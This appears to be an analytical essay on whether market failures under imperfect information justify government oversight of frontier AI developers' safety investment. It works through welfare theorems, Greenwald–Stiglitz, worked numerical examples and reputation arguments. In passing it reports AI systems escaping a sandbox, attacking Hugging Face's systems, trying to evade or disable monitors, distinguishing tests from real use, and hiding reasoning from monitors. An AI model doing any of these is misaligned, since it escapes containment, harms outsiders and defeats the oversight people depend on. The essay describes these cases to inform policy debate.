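# Do market failures under imperfect information justify government oversight of frontier AI developers' safety investment?

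## Safety investment and the ways a market can fail to supply it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the ones that write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. There are not many such companies. When the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, graded the leading ones on safety in July 2026, it picked nine, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. (xAI appears under the name SpaceXAI in Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.)

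High costs keep the number of frontier AI developers small. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

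Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its models less likely or less severe. Testing is the most familiar kind. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind runs automated safety checks on its Gemini models and employs "red teams", specialists who try to trick a model into misbehaving. Alignment research, on how to get models to do what people intend, is another. For example, interpretability researchers try to trace which of a model's billions of internal numbers produced a given answer, though not yet very reliably.

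Security mostly means guarding those numbers, the model's "weights", because a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Monitoring means watching what a model does once it is running. According to Kumari, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it had tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which AI agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

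Developers can also delay a release for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, then its most powerful model, only to a handful of trusted organisations, because it was very good at finding security holes, which criminals could exploit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as later saying that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

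A company that cared only about profit would still pay for some safety measures. It would secure its model weights because they are its most valuable property, and it would train its models to follow instructions because such models sell better. Delaying a finished product for months is harder to justify by profit, and so is pausing training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. How many of these costlier measures will companies take when they are competing with each other?

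### What competition achieves, and on what conditions

Economists' benchmark for questions like this is the first theorem of welfare economics. Suppose there is a market for everything people care about, everyone knows what they are buying and selling, no firm is big enough to set prices, and no transaction helps or harms an outsider. Then competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto, who stated an early version of the theorem in 1906. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the modern proofs in 1951.

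If a rearrangement of the economy would leave one woman better off and nobody worse off, it must be worth more at market prices than the present one. What she would have must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it already. What everyone else would have must cost at least what they spend now, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. But firms already produce whatever is worth most at market prices, since that is how they make the most profit, so the economy cannot produce the rearrangement.

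The result concerns waste and is silent on fairness. An economy in which one man owns everything can be Pareto efficient.

For AI safety, the conditions would roughly mean that customers could identify safer models and pay extra for them, and that bystanders whom a model might hurt could somehow charge the developer for the risk or pay it to take more care. Developers would then buy safety until another dollar of it was worth less than a dollar to everyone concerned combined, and a regulator could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

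No real market meets all of these conditions, yet few people call for a dedicated authority to oversee the market for bread. The right remedy depends on which condition fails and how badly.

### The failures that bear on AI safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price. An incident in the summer of 2026 is an unusually clear example. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges when the agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was not a party to the test, and no customer had dealt with the models because OpenAI had not released them.

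Suppose a stronger sandbox costs a developer $10 million and would prevent expected losses of $4 million to the developer and $30 million to outsiders. The total benefit is $34 million, which is $24 million more than the cost, but a developer that counts only its own losses will not buy the sandbox.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Much safety knowledge becomes a public good once somebody publishes it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats. Any developer can now apply that research without having paid for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that rivals will adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes in this way. But a company that expects to read its rivals' findings for free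 has less reason to pay for its own. If it keeps a discovery secret instead, everyone else's models stay more dangerous than they need to be. Not all safety investment is a public good, since a guard at one company's data centre does not protect another company's.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows more than the other. A developer knows what data went into its model, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

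Information asymmetry alone can ruin a market, even if nobody outside the market is harmed. George Akerlof showed how in a 1970 article about used cars. To illustrate, suppose half the cars for sale are sound and half are "lemons", and only the sellers know which is which. A sound car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most $8,500, the average value to buyers. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so buyers realize that only lemons are left and the price falls to $5,000. No sound cars are sold, even though every such sale would have made both sides better off. This is called adverse selection, where bad products crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart.

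If a hospital is choosing between two AI models and can't tell that one had an extra three months of safety work, it won't pay more for that model, and the developer will earn no return on the extra work. There is some evidence that standard benchmarks miss such differences. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable ones. A buyer who relies on benchmarks could therefore be misled, though the study doesn't show that safer models are losing sales.

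Adverse selection is easy to confuse with externality, but the two need different remedies. A trustworthy safety label would solve the hospital's problem, because the hospital cares whether its patients get bad advice. The same label would do little for Hugging Face, because a customer may know that a developer's experiments endanger strangers and buy from it anyway.

Moral hazard means taking less care because others bear the loss or cannot observe the care taken, as when a driver parks carelessly once the car is insured. An AI developer that promises eight weeks of testing before a launch may be tempted to stop after five if a rival is about to launch first and nobody outside can count the weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a real example of care that outsiders can't observe. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when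 training starts. It still thinks Anthropic probably did move the date, because the company had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### Three gaps in knowledge

"The developer knows more" covers several situations, and it makes a great difference who lacks the knowledge.

Customers know less than developers about the product they are buying, and they have a reason to want that gap closed. This is the used-car problem, and buyers and sellers have more practice closing it than any other information gap, through means such as warranties, brand names and independent reviewers.

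Regulators also know less than developers, and their gap is wider because they need to know about systems that aren't yet on sale. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and the Hugging Face attack came from that non-public part of the business. Outsiders who see inside these companies often do so by invitation. In the autumn of 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. They could do so because Anthropic had let them review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

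Some facts about a model's safety are unknown even to its developer. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, or be sure that testing has found its dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, which means that good behaviour in the test may not carry over. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays reporting by Axios that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, so the claim deserves some caution, but if it is right, the developer does not fully understand its own product.

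This last gap is shared ignorance, and disclosure alone cannot close it. A law can force a developer to disclose only what it already knows. Someone has to pay to find out the rest, which raises the public-good problem again.

### Forms of government oversight

Government oversight of safety investment can mean anything from asking for a document to forbidding a product. From lightest to heaviest, the main forms are these:

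1. Disclosure. The developer must publish certain facts, such as how it assesses risk and what its tests found, and the state leaves the spending decision alone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the case for starting around here: the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and the paper sets out 15 regulatory goals to that end.
2. Incident reports. The developer must tell an authority when something goes wrong, including things that go wrong behind closed doors.
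3. Audits. Somebody other than the developer checks its models or its compliance with its own policies. Amodei wants a strong version, in which evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee.
4. Standards. The state, or a body it appoints, fixes a minimum of care: which tests a developer must run, or how well it must guard its weights. Some developers now ask for common rules themselves, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers a starting point for shared ones.
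5. Licences. The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The United States came close to this informally in 2026, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess what the model could do, as Hiscott and colleagues report.

Real proposals mix these. California's November 2026 proposal, summarised in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), combined independent monitors in the laboratories with emergency shutdowns.

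Heavier forms of oversight require more from the regulator as well as the developer. An agency can run a disclosure rule while understanding very little about AI, as long as somebody reads the disclosures. To grant or refuse a licence, it has to judge whether a model is safe enough, which even the developer may be unable to do under shared ignorance.

The argument over oversight involves two questions: whether the market fails, meaning that developers left to themselves spend too little on safety, and whether government would do better. A good deal of confusion comes from answering one and claiming to have answered the other. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that a government could generally improve on markets with imperfect information, even if it knew no more than market participants do, but legislatures and agencies would still have to find the right policy and carry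 it out. People who believe that developers badly underspend can therefore still oppose licences, because they expect the licensing agency to make things worse. It is also possible to think that spending is about right and still want compulsory audits, because outsiders currently have no good way to check.

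## The case that markets supply too little safety

Supporters of public oversight argue that a developer pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made a similar argument in a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May. He thinks modern economies may be better at generating dangerous capabilities than at building the safeguards to control them. He argues that existing institutions are likely to underinvest in preventing human extinction, partly because the benefits go to future generations and to the whole world, and partly because competition rewards capability more than safety.

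In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety and security. They hoped that companies could solve much of the problem by cooperating. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, doubts that companies can manage it alone. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he calls for some way to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

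The economic case that markets supply too little safety has two parts, one about information and one about harm to outsiders. A famous theorem supports the first.

### The Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem

Economists used to answer worries about imperfect information by treating information as a cost like any other. Having to pay for steel doesn't make an economy inefficient, and neither does having to pay for information, so once that cost is counted, perhaps the market does as well as anything could. Stiglitz (2000), in *The Contributions of the Economics of Information to Twentieth Century Economics*, associates this hope with the Chicago School and especially with George Stigler, who argued in 1967 that many apparent flaws in capital markets were just transaction costs.

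*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that real markets are almost never constrained Pareto efficient. This means that a government with the same limits on its information as the market could almost always make some people better off without harming others. This test is fairer than comparing the market with an all-knowing government, which could obviously improve on a market full of ignorant people.

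Their proof begins with things that affect people but have no price. Pollution is an obvious example, and the average quality of used cars on sale is a less obvious one. Each seller's decision slightly changes that average, and every buyer cares about it, but no seller earns anything by raising it.

Suppose the government puts a very small tax on some good, then sends each household a cheque or a bill that leaves it exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the economy was inefficient, because the government could give that money to someone without making anyone worse off.

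Most of the tax's effects cancel out. Where a price rises, buyers lose what sellers gain, and the sellers' profits end up with households anyway. The tax revenue comes in and goes out again as compensation. People and firms also change what they buy and make, but they had already chosen what suited them best, so a tiny move away from it costs them next to nothing. (Economists call this last step the envelope theorem.) All that remains is whatever the tax does to the unpriced things:

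dR/dt = Π − B

Here R is the government's leftover money and t is the tax rate, starting from zero. Π is the extra profit that firms make because the unpriced things have changed. B is the extra money that households need, for the same reason, to stay as well off as they were. Suppose a tax on coal makes the air slightly cleaner. Laundries earn $3 million more, so Π is 3, and households need $2 million less to stay as well off as before, so B is −2. The government gains $5 million. If this figure had been negative, a small subsidy on coal would have produced a gain instead.

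The market is efficient only if the net effect of every tax the government could try is exactly zero. This happens if no tax changes any of the unpriced things. Otherwise, the effects on firms and households have to cancel, for example because firms gain $3 million and households need exactly $3 million more to be as well off as before. Greenwald and Stiglitz call this a special case and think it unlikely to hold in general.

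The formula becomes simple when buyers know only the average quality, as in the used-car market. A higher average raises the profits of firms that buy the product and reduces the money households need to be as well off as before. Both effects leave the government with more money, so any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality can make everyone better off.

A small subsidy can produce a net gain even though better goods usually cost more to supply, because sellers have already weighed that cost in deciding whether to sell. If the owner of a good car is undecided, a small subsidy can persuade him to sell and leave him practically no worse off, while every buyer in the market gets a slightly better chance of a good car. The government doesn't need to know which cars are good, because it can inspect a random sample before and after the subsidy to see whether average quality has risen.

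The hospital is in the same position as the car buyer because it can't detect three extra months of safety work. Under the theorem's assumptions, a small subsidy for testing could make everyone better off if it made the average model safer.

The theorem's application to moral hazard may be a closer fit, because AI developers choose how careful to be, whereas a used car is either good or bad. Greenwald and Stiglitz consider households that take too little care to avoid accidents because they are insured. Each household's carelessness raises everyone's premiums very slightly, and no household takes that into account. The government can't observe how careful people are, but it can subsidise fire extinguishers and tax alcohol. The resulting gain equals the fall in expected insurance payments, which can be measured. Similarly, a government that couldn't see how carefully a developer worked could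 subsidise things that careful developers buy more of, such as outside testing or more secure hardware.

### Exceptional markets and exceptional harms

None of this refutes the first theorem of welfare economics. Greenwald and Stiglitz regard the theorem as an achievement because it identified what turned out to be "the singular set of circumstances" in which markets are efficient. Stiglitz later wrote that competitive markets are not efficient whenever information is imperfect or people can't insure against every risk, which is "essentially almost always".

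Markets in any industry are efficient only under exceptional conditions, so supporters of oversight need a reason to worry about frontier AI in particular. They usually argue that its worst harms would be rare, unprecedented and irreversible, and that markets handle such harms especially badly.

Insurers set prices from experience. They know roughly how many cars will crash next year because millions of people drove last year. For a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, they may have no record and have to guess. Rarity also makes it hard for a careful developer to prove that its model is safer. It can show in an afternoon that its model writes better code than a rival's. But to show with 95% confidence that the model fails disastrously less than once in 10,000 uses, it would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster.

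When a harm has no precedent, it may have no price. Stiglitz points out that markets can't exist for contingencies nobody has conceived of. People can't buy insurance against an accident nobody has imagined, or demand a discount for bearing the risk.

Irreversible harm removes the benefit of repeat dealing. Diners who get an occasional bad oyster learn which restaurants are careless and eat elsewhere next time. Customers can't learn this way if the first serious failure leaves them no chance to choose again.

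Even some free-market advocates accept part of this argument. *Apocalypse Next*, a study of global catastrophic risks published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, says there is evidence that markets do not price risk correctly and so fail at their central job of gathering and passing on information. But it also says that policymakers' thinking about such risks rests on incorrect statistical assumptions. If both claims are right, the potential for exceptional harm is a reason to distrust the market's price for AI risk, but not a reason to trust the government's estimate.

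In *The Economics of Catastrophes*, Zeckhauser (1996) argued that human action often makes catastrophes worse because people have the wrong incentives, particularly when many people act separately and the combined result is bad for all of them. He considered liability, insurance and regulation as possible remedies. Someone could accept everything in this section so far and still prefer liability or insurance to regulation.

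### Harm that never reaches the developer's accounts

The case depends on an externality as well as imperfect information. Bengio and colleagues list market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries and slow institutions.

Those who think markets supply too little safety argue that companies have less incentive to invest in it when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to their source. If a model helps criminals defraud ten million people of $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but hardly any victims will think it worth hiring a lawyer. Many possible harms also fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people using AI systems to make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of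 developing the product.

A developer that takes more care may also lose business to one that takes less, because extra testing delays its release. Countries face a similar problem when they see AI as strategically important and suspect that other countries aren't being careful.

The law could in principle make the developer pay for harm, and victims can already sue. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate. Harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, especially when the developer doesn't fully disclose how it manages risk. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the organisation that deployed it and the person who used it. AI agents that act with less human supervision make liability even harder to assign.

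A developer may also not have enough money to pay for a very large harm. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion. Even if a court took the entire company, its owners' loss would equal only 16% of the damage, and they would have no financial reason to worry about the rest.

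Bengio and colleagues write only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives and what would be best for society, and they don't estimate how large it is. Their review supports the claim that developers have weak incentives to invest in safety, but it makes no policy recommendations. They also warn that governments acting on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful policies, and that major laws take years to pass while AI models improve from month to month.

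### How much would better information help?

If the market fails in two ways, an example with invented numbers can show what determines how much fixing each failure would achieve.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. The developer would bear $100 billion of the loss, its customers another $100 billion and outsiders the remaining $800 billion. If the developer spends s billion dollars on safety, the probability of the disaster is 0.02e^(−s), which is 2% with no spending and halves with every additional $0.69 billion.

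Suppose first that customers can't see how much the developer spends, so it considers only the $100 billion it would itself lose in a disaster. If it spends nothing, it has a 2% chance of losing that sum, an expected loss of $2 billion. It chooses s to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, s + 2e^(−s). This total is lowest when the next dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so 2e^(−s) = 1 and s = ln 2, or about $0.69 billion. That spending halves the chance of disaster, from 2% to 1%.

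If customers can see the safety work and value it correctly, they will pay more for a safer model, up to the amount by which it reduces their own expected losses. The developer therefore acts as though $200 billion were at stake. It minimises s + 4e^(−s) by spending ln 4, or about $1.39 billion, which reduces the risk to 0.5%.

If the developer counted everybody's losses, it would minimise s + 20e^(−s). It would spend ln 20, or about $3 billion, and leave a risk of 0.1%.

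| | Safety spending ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($bn) | Spending plus expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot see safety | 0.69 | 1% | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Customers see safety and pay for it | 1.39 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Everyone's losses count | 3.00 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Giving customers perfect information raises the developer's safety spending by $0.69 billion, which closes about 30% of the $2.3 billion gap between what the developer spends and what would be best. The other 70% comes from externalities, which better information for customers does not correct.

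The information remedy looks better if you measure harm instead of spending. It lowers the total cost of spending and expected harm from $10.7 billion to $6.4 billion, about 64% of the greatest possible improvement. The first few precautions do the most good, so a policy that gets a developer less than a third of the way to the ideal budget can still prevent most of the avoidable harm. Someone who expects stronger regulation to be costly or clumsy might reasonably settle for good information. On these numbers, that would forgo $2.4 billion, so stronger regulation would be a mistake only if it cost more than that.

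These shares depend heavily on who gets hurt. If customers bore $400 billion of the loss and outsiders $500 billion, good information would close 70% of the spending gap. If customers bore only $10 billion and outsiders $890 billion, it would close about 4%. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is closer to the first case, and the attack on Hugging Face is more like the second. How far someone trusts markets with AI safety should therefore depend quite a lot on which harms worry them most.

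The example also makes the market look better than it otherwise would by assuming that the developer would actually pay its $100 billion. A developer with only $40 billion to lose would disregard any losses beyond that. If customers were uninformed, its expected loss without safety spending would be $0.8 billion, and no spending would be worthwhile because the first dollar would save it only 80 cents.

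### How far the theorem reaches

The example is persuasive mostly because of the externality, which economists understood long before 1986. The Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem supports the case for oversight less than people sometimes suppose.

For one thing, the 1986 result shows that an improvement exists, but not that it is large. Its formula identifies a small change that would help, but not how much could be gained in total. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, finds it most plausible that the economy is "always slightly inefficient", with only the extreme cases easy to detect. He compares the opposite view to assuming that anyone who isn't in hospital with a high fever must be in perfect health. This is a fair objection to the view that markets are perfect, but a slight inefficiency may not justify oversight. The 1986 model assumes that the government can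 collect taxes and hand out money at no cost, whereas a real agency has to pay salaries and the companies it regulates have to fill in forms.

The theorem also concerns small taxes and subsidies, whose effects on buyers, sellers and existing plans cancel out because the change is so small. A licensing system that keeps a model off the market for a year is a big change, so its effects won't cancel in the same way. It may still be a good idea, but its supporters have to weigh its costs and benefits directly.

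The theorem doesn't always favour more safety spending. Greenwald and Stiglitz also examine signalling, where sellers pay for something that distinguishes them from worse sellers, as workers do when they get degrees. If the degrees don't make anyone more productive or help match people to the right jobs, a small tax that discourages people from getting them is beneficial, because workers are spending money only to rank higher than other workers. Some safety spending might be like this. A developer could spend heavily on impressive reports and high scores on public tests that reassure customers without making its models safer. In that case the market might supply too much of the safety spending that customers can see and too little of the kind they can't, and a general subsidy would encourage both.

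The model also assumes that every firm is too small to influence prices, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. A company with market power already charges more than its product costs to make, so some people who would have paid that cost go without. If a tax raises the price further, each lost sale is a real loss that the envelope theorem no longer lets us ignore. Greenwald and Stiglitz admit that their policy prescriptions stop being simple when an economy has several distortions, although they say that markets would still be inefficient. They think that one effect will sometimes dominate the others. A tax on alcohol has many indirect effects, for example, but it may be enough to know how it changes the accident rate. There is no comparable rate to measure for AI's worst risks, because the worst accidents haven't happened.

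Compensation is harder in practice than in the proof. To ensure nobody loses, the government must know who needs compensating and by how much. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that it can often do this without knowing which type each person is, as long as it knows what the types are like and can tax more goods than there are types. They concede that this requires much more information than sending each household the right cheque. A real safety rule for AI would almost certainly leave some people worse off, such as a developer's shareholders or customers who wanted the model sooner. The rule might still be well worth having, but it wouldn't make everyone better off in the theorem's sense.

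Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that their proof ignores the political processes by which their taxes would come about. They add that critics may therefore claim they haven't shown that an improvement is actually possible. Harold Demsetz had complained in 1969 that economists compare real markets with ideal governments, and Greenwald and Stiglitz don't answer that complaint in the footnote.

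Other economists have disputed the theorem on theoretical grounds. Edward Prescott and Robert Townsend asked what would happen if people could trade a much richer set of contracts, including contracts with an element of chance. In *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information* (1983), they applied the standard theory of competition to an economy in which only the people themselves know their changing preferences. In 1984 they extended this approach to moral hazard and adverse selection, and found that competitive markets could be constrained efficient under moral hazard but faced serious problems under adverse selection.

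*Information and Economic Efficiency*, by Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, describes two sets of papers, one finding that markets are constrained efficient under seemingly general conditions and the other finding that they are not. It traces the disagreement to different assumptions, so the mathematics on both sides can be right. For example, a fire insurer that can see everything its customers buy can offer a discount to people with fire extinguishers and charge drinkers more, so the government doesn't need to subsidise extinguishers or tax alcohol. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept this in their 1986 paper. They say the policy question is whether insurers can monitor what each household consumes, or whether it is easier for the government to influence consumption through taxes.

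For AI, the equivalent would be a contract that let a hospital or an insurer specify how a developer must test its model and send somebody to check. Large customers may be able to get such contracts, and if they can, then under the theorem the government has little reason to step in on their behalf. But the contracts would not help people who were never going to sign one with the developer. In the worked example, perfect contracts between developers and customers would take us from the first row of the table to the second, but somebody would have to represent the outsiders for us to reach the third.

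The theorem still refutes one argument against oversight, that imperfect information is just another cost and markets deal with it as well as anything could. Anyone who wants to leave AI safety to the market has to show that the losses are small or that the government would make things worse. The case for a regulator depends on showing that the losses are large, and the externality is much better evidence of that than the theorem is.

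### Benefits that developers do not capture

Critics of the externality argument object that it ignores the benefits to outsiders. Nearly every technology does some harm to outsiders, and AI may be unusual only in that its effects, good and bad, will be large. If researchers use a model to find a cheap cure for a disease, the developer will collect a subscription fee while millions of patients get most of the benefit. A tax on AI development makes sense only if the harms to outsiders outweigh benefits like these. If the benefits are greater, the same reasoning would seem to justify a subsidy.

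This is a good objection to the claim that there is too much AI, but a much weaker one to the claim that each model has too little safety, which is a separate distortion. In the earlier example, the developer spends $0.69 billion on safety. At that point, another dollar of safety spending would prevent about $10 of expected harm, but the developer would save only $1. This is true whether the model gives outsiders $50 billion of free benefits or none. If the free benefits are large, society should want more models and should also want each one to be safer. The government could pay for useful applications of AI and require more safety work at the same time.

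The two distortions do affect each other if safety rules are expensive enough to stop a developer from releasing a model, because outsiders then lose the benefits along with the risk. The connection is even closer when safety takes the form of delay. Suppose waiting six weeks would spare outsiders $3 billion of expected harm but cost them $4 billion by delaying the benefits. Waiting would leave them $1 billion worse off on balance, so a developer that ignored outsiders would, if anything, be too willing to wait. Spending on monitoring or on guarding a model's weights doesn't have this problem unless it slows the release. Regulators can therefore mostly ignore the uncaptured benefits when requiring better security, but they need to consider them when requiring longer pauses.

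Critics of the externality argument also argue that if AI threatened to kill everyone, it would kill the developers too, so a rational developer that understood the danger would not want to race ahead. On this view, the problem is that developers may act unwisely out of ignorance, since the effects of widespread AI use over several decades are hard to predict. That would call for research into those effects more than for a tax.

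Developers share in the worst risks of their products to an unusual degree. A factory owner can live away from the pollution he causes, but an AI developer could not escape human extinction. Developers still bear only part of the risk they create. Suppose the founder of an AI company expects to make $50 billion if his next model succeeds, and believes there is a 1% chance that it will kill everyone. He might decide to take that chance, which would expose some eight billion other people to the same risk without giving them the $50 billion.

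The point about ignorance is harder to dismiss, because it changes what oversight should be for. The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the expected harm, but nobody can set that tax without some idea of the harm, and under shared ignorance neither the government nor the developer has one. Research would help, but much of it is a public good. Supporters of oversight can therefore accept that ignorance is the main problem and still want the government to fund research or make developers investigate their own models. But they can't use the size of the externality to justify a precise level of safety spending, because nobody knows that size.

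## The case that reputation, customers and investors are enough

Some people accept that customers can't see how much safety work goes into an AI model but still see no need for a regulator. They think a developer with unsafe models will lose customers and investors, and that fear of this will make developers careful. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, are prominent defenders of this view in 2026.

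Jensen Huang told a conference in San Francisco in September, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and said that market forces were already in place (Infobae 2026, *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones*). In his view, a company that isn't confident its product is safe should take its time and not release it.

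Huang supports some regulation. In a June interview carried by CP24 (2026), he stressed that AI needed government regulation and safety standards. In September he told a New York Times podcast that he would add rules for self-driving cars if any were missing, and that AI companies shouldn't get exemptions from antitrust or liability law, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that he would close any laboratory that had no way to contain its experiments. He seems to think that customers and existing law are enough for AI in general, and that new rules should deal with particular products.

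Zuckerberg's argument relies more on customers. In an interview, he said he sees "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He predicts that "trust and alignment" will set AI models apart, because nobody will want an agent that departs from its instructions (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). He also says that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, without asking its rivals to wait (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

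Both men run companies that could lose money if new rules slowed AI down. That is a reason to check their argument, but not to dismiss it. Economists with no financial stake in AI worked out most of it more than 40 years ago.

### How reputation enforces a promise

In Akerlof's market for used cars, the seller doesn't expect to meet the buyer again. An AI developer hopes to sell to the same hospital every month for years, so it could lose future sales by cheating.

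A seller that breaks a promise gains something now but loses the profits it would have made from repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the seller will keep its promise if, and only if, those lost profits are worth more to it today than the gain.

Suppose a developer has promised its customers a programme of safety testing. It could save c dollars a year by secretly skipping the tests. Each year there is a probability q that customers find out, in which case it loses F, the present value of all the future profits that depend on their trust. F is often called the value of the firm's franchise. The developer will do the tests if

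c < qF

If, to use illustrative numbers, the tests cost $1 billion a year and the franchise is worth $500 billion, the developer will keep its promise as long as the chance of discovery is above 0.2% a year. A developer that gets away with cheating this year faces the same choice next year, so the threshold stays the same.

If 100 employees know about the missing tests, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist in a given year, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 9.5%, nearly 50 times the one in 500 needed. Employees do speak up. The Express Tribune mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised how leading developers approach safety.

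Customers have to pay for this protection. If competition drove prices down to cost, firms would have no future profits to lose (F would be zero) and their promises would be worthless. So reputation works only if trusted firms can charge more than their costs. Carl Shapiro explained in 1983 why rivals don't compete this premium away. A new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers learn that they are good, and the later premium is its return on that early loss. The longer customers take to learn, the larger the premium has to be.

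Klein and Leffler's theory also explains why firms might spend money on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers' trust, such as advertising. A company that has spent $1 billion on its brand has more to lose by cheating. A data centre gives customers less assurance, because a disgraced developer could rent it to somebody else.

Reputation has worked well in the computer chip industry. In 1994 a mathematics professor noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Intel played down the flaw at first, but within weeks it offered to replace every chip, and it set aside $475 million for the cost. Chip makers have good reason to check their work. Huang says that 80% of Nvidia's research and development resources go to verification, according to 董 (Dong)'s Chinese account of the podcast, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*.

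In the same interview, Huang estimated that AI laboratories do roughly the opposite, putting about 80% of their effort into making models more capable and 20% into evaluating their safety. He thinks they should gradually reverse the proportions. His estimate is a rough guess by an outsider, but if it is right, market forces have so far produced far less checking in AI than in chips, which is in tension with his view that those forces are enough.

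### When discovery comes too late

The 0.2% threshold depends on generous assumptions about all three quantities in the condition.

A developer caught skipping tests would probably not lose its whole franchise. Some customers would stay because switching is a nuisance, and others because they suspect its rivals of skipping tests too. If discovery cost the developer 5% of its $500 billion franchise, or $25 billion, the chance of discovery would have to be above 4% to deter it from skipping tests. If discovery cost it only 1%, the chance would have to be above 20%.

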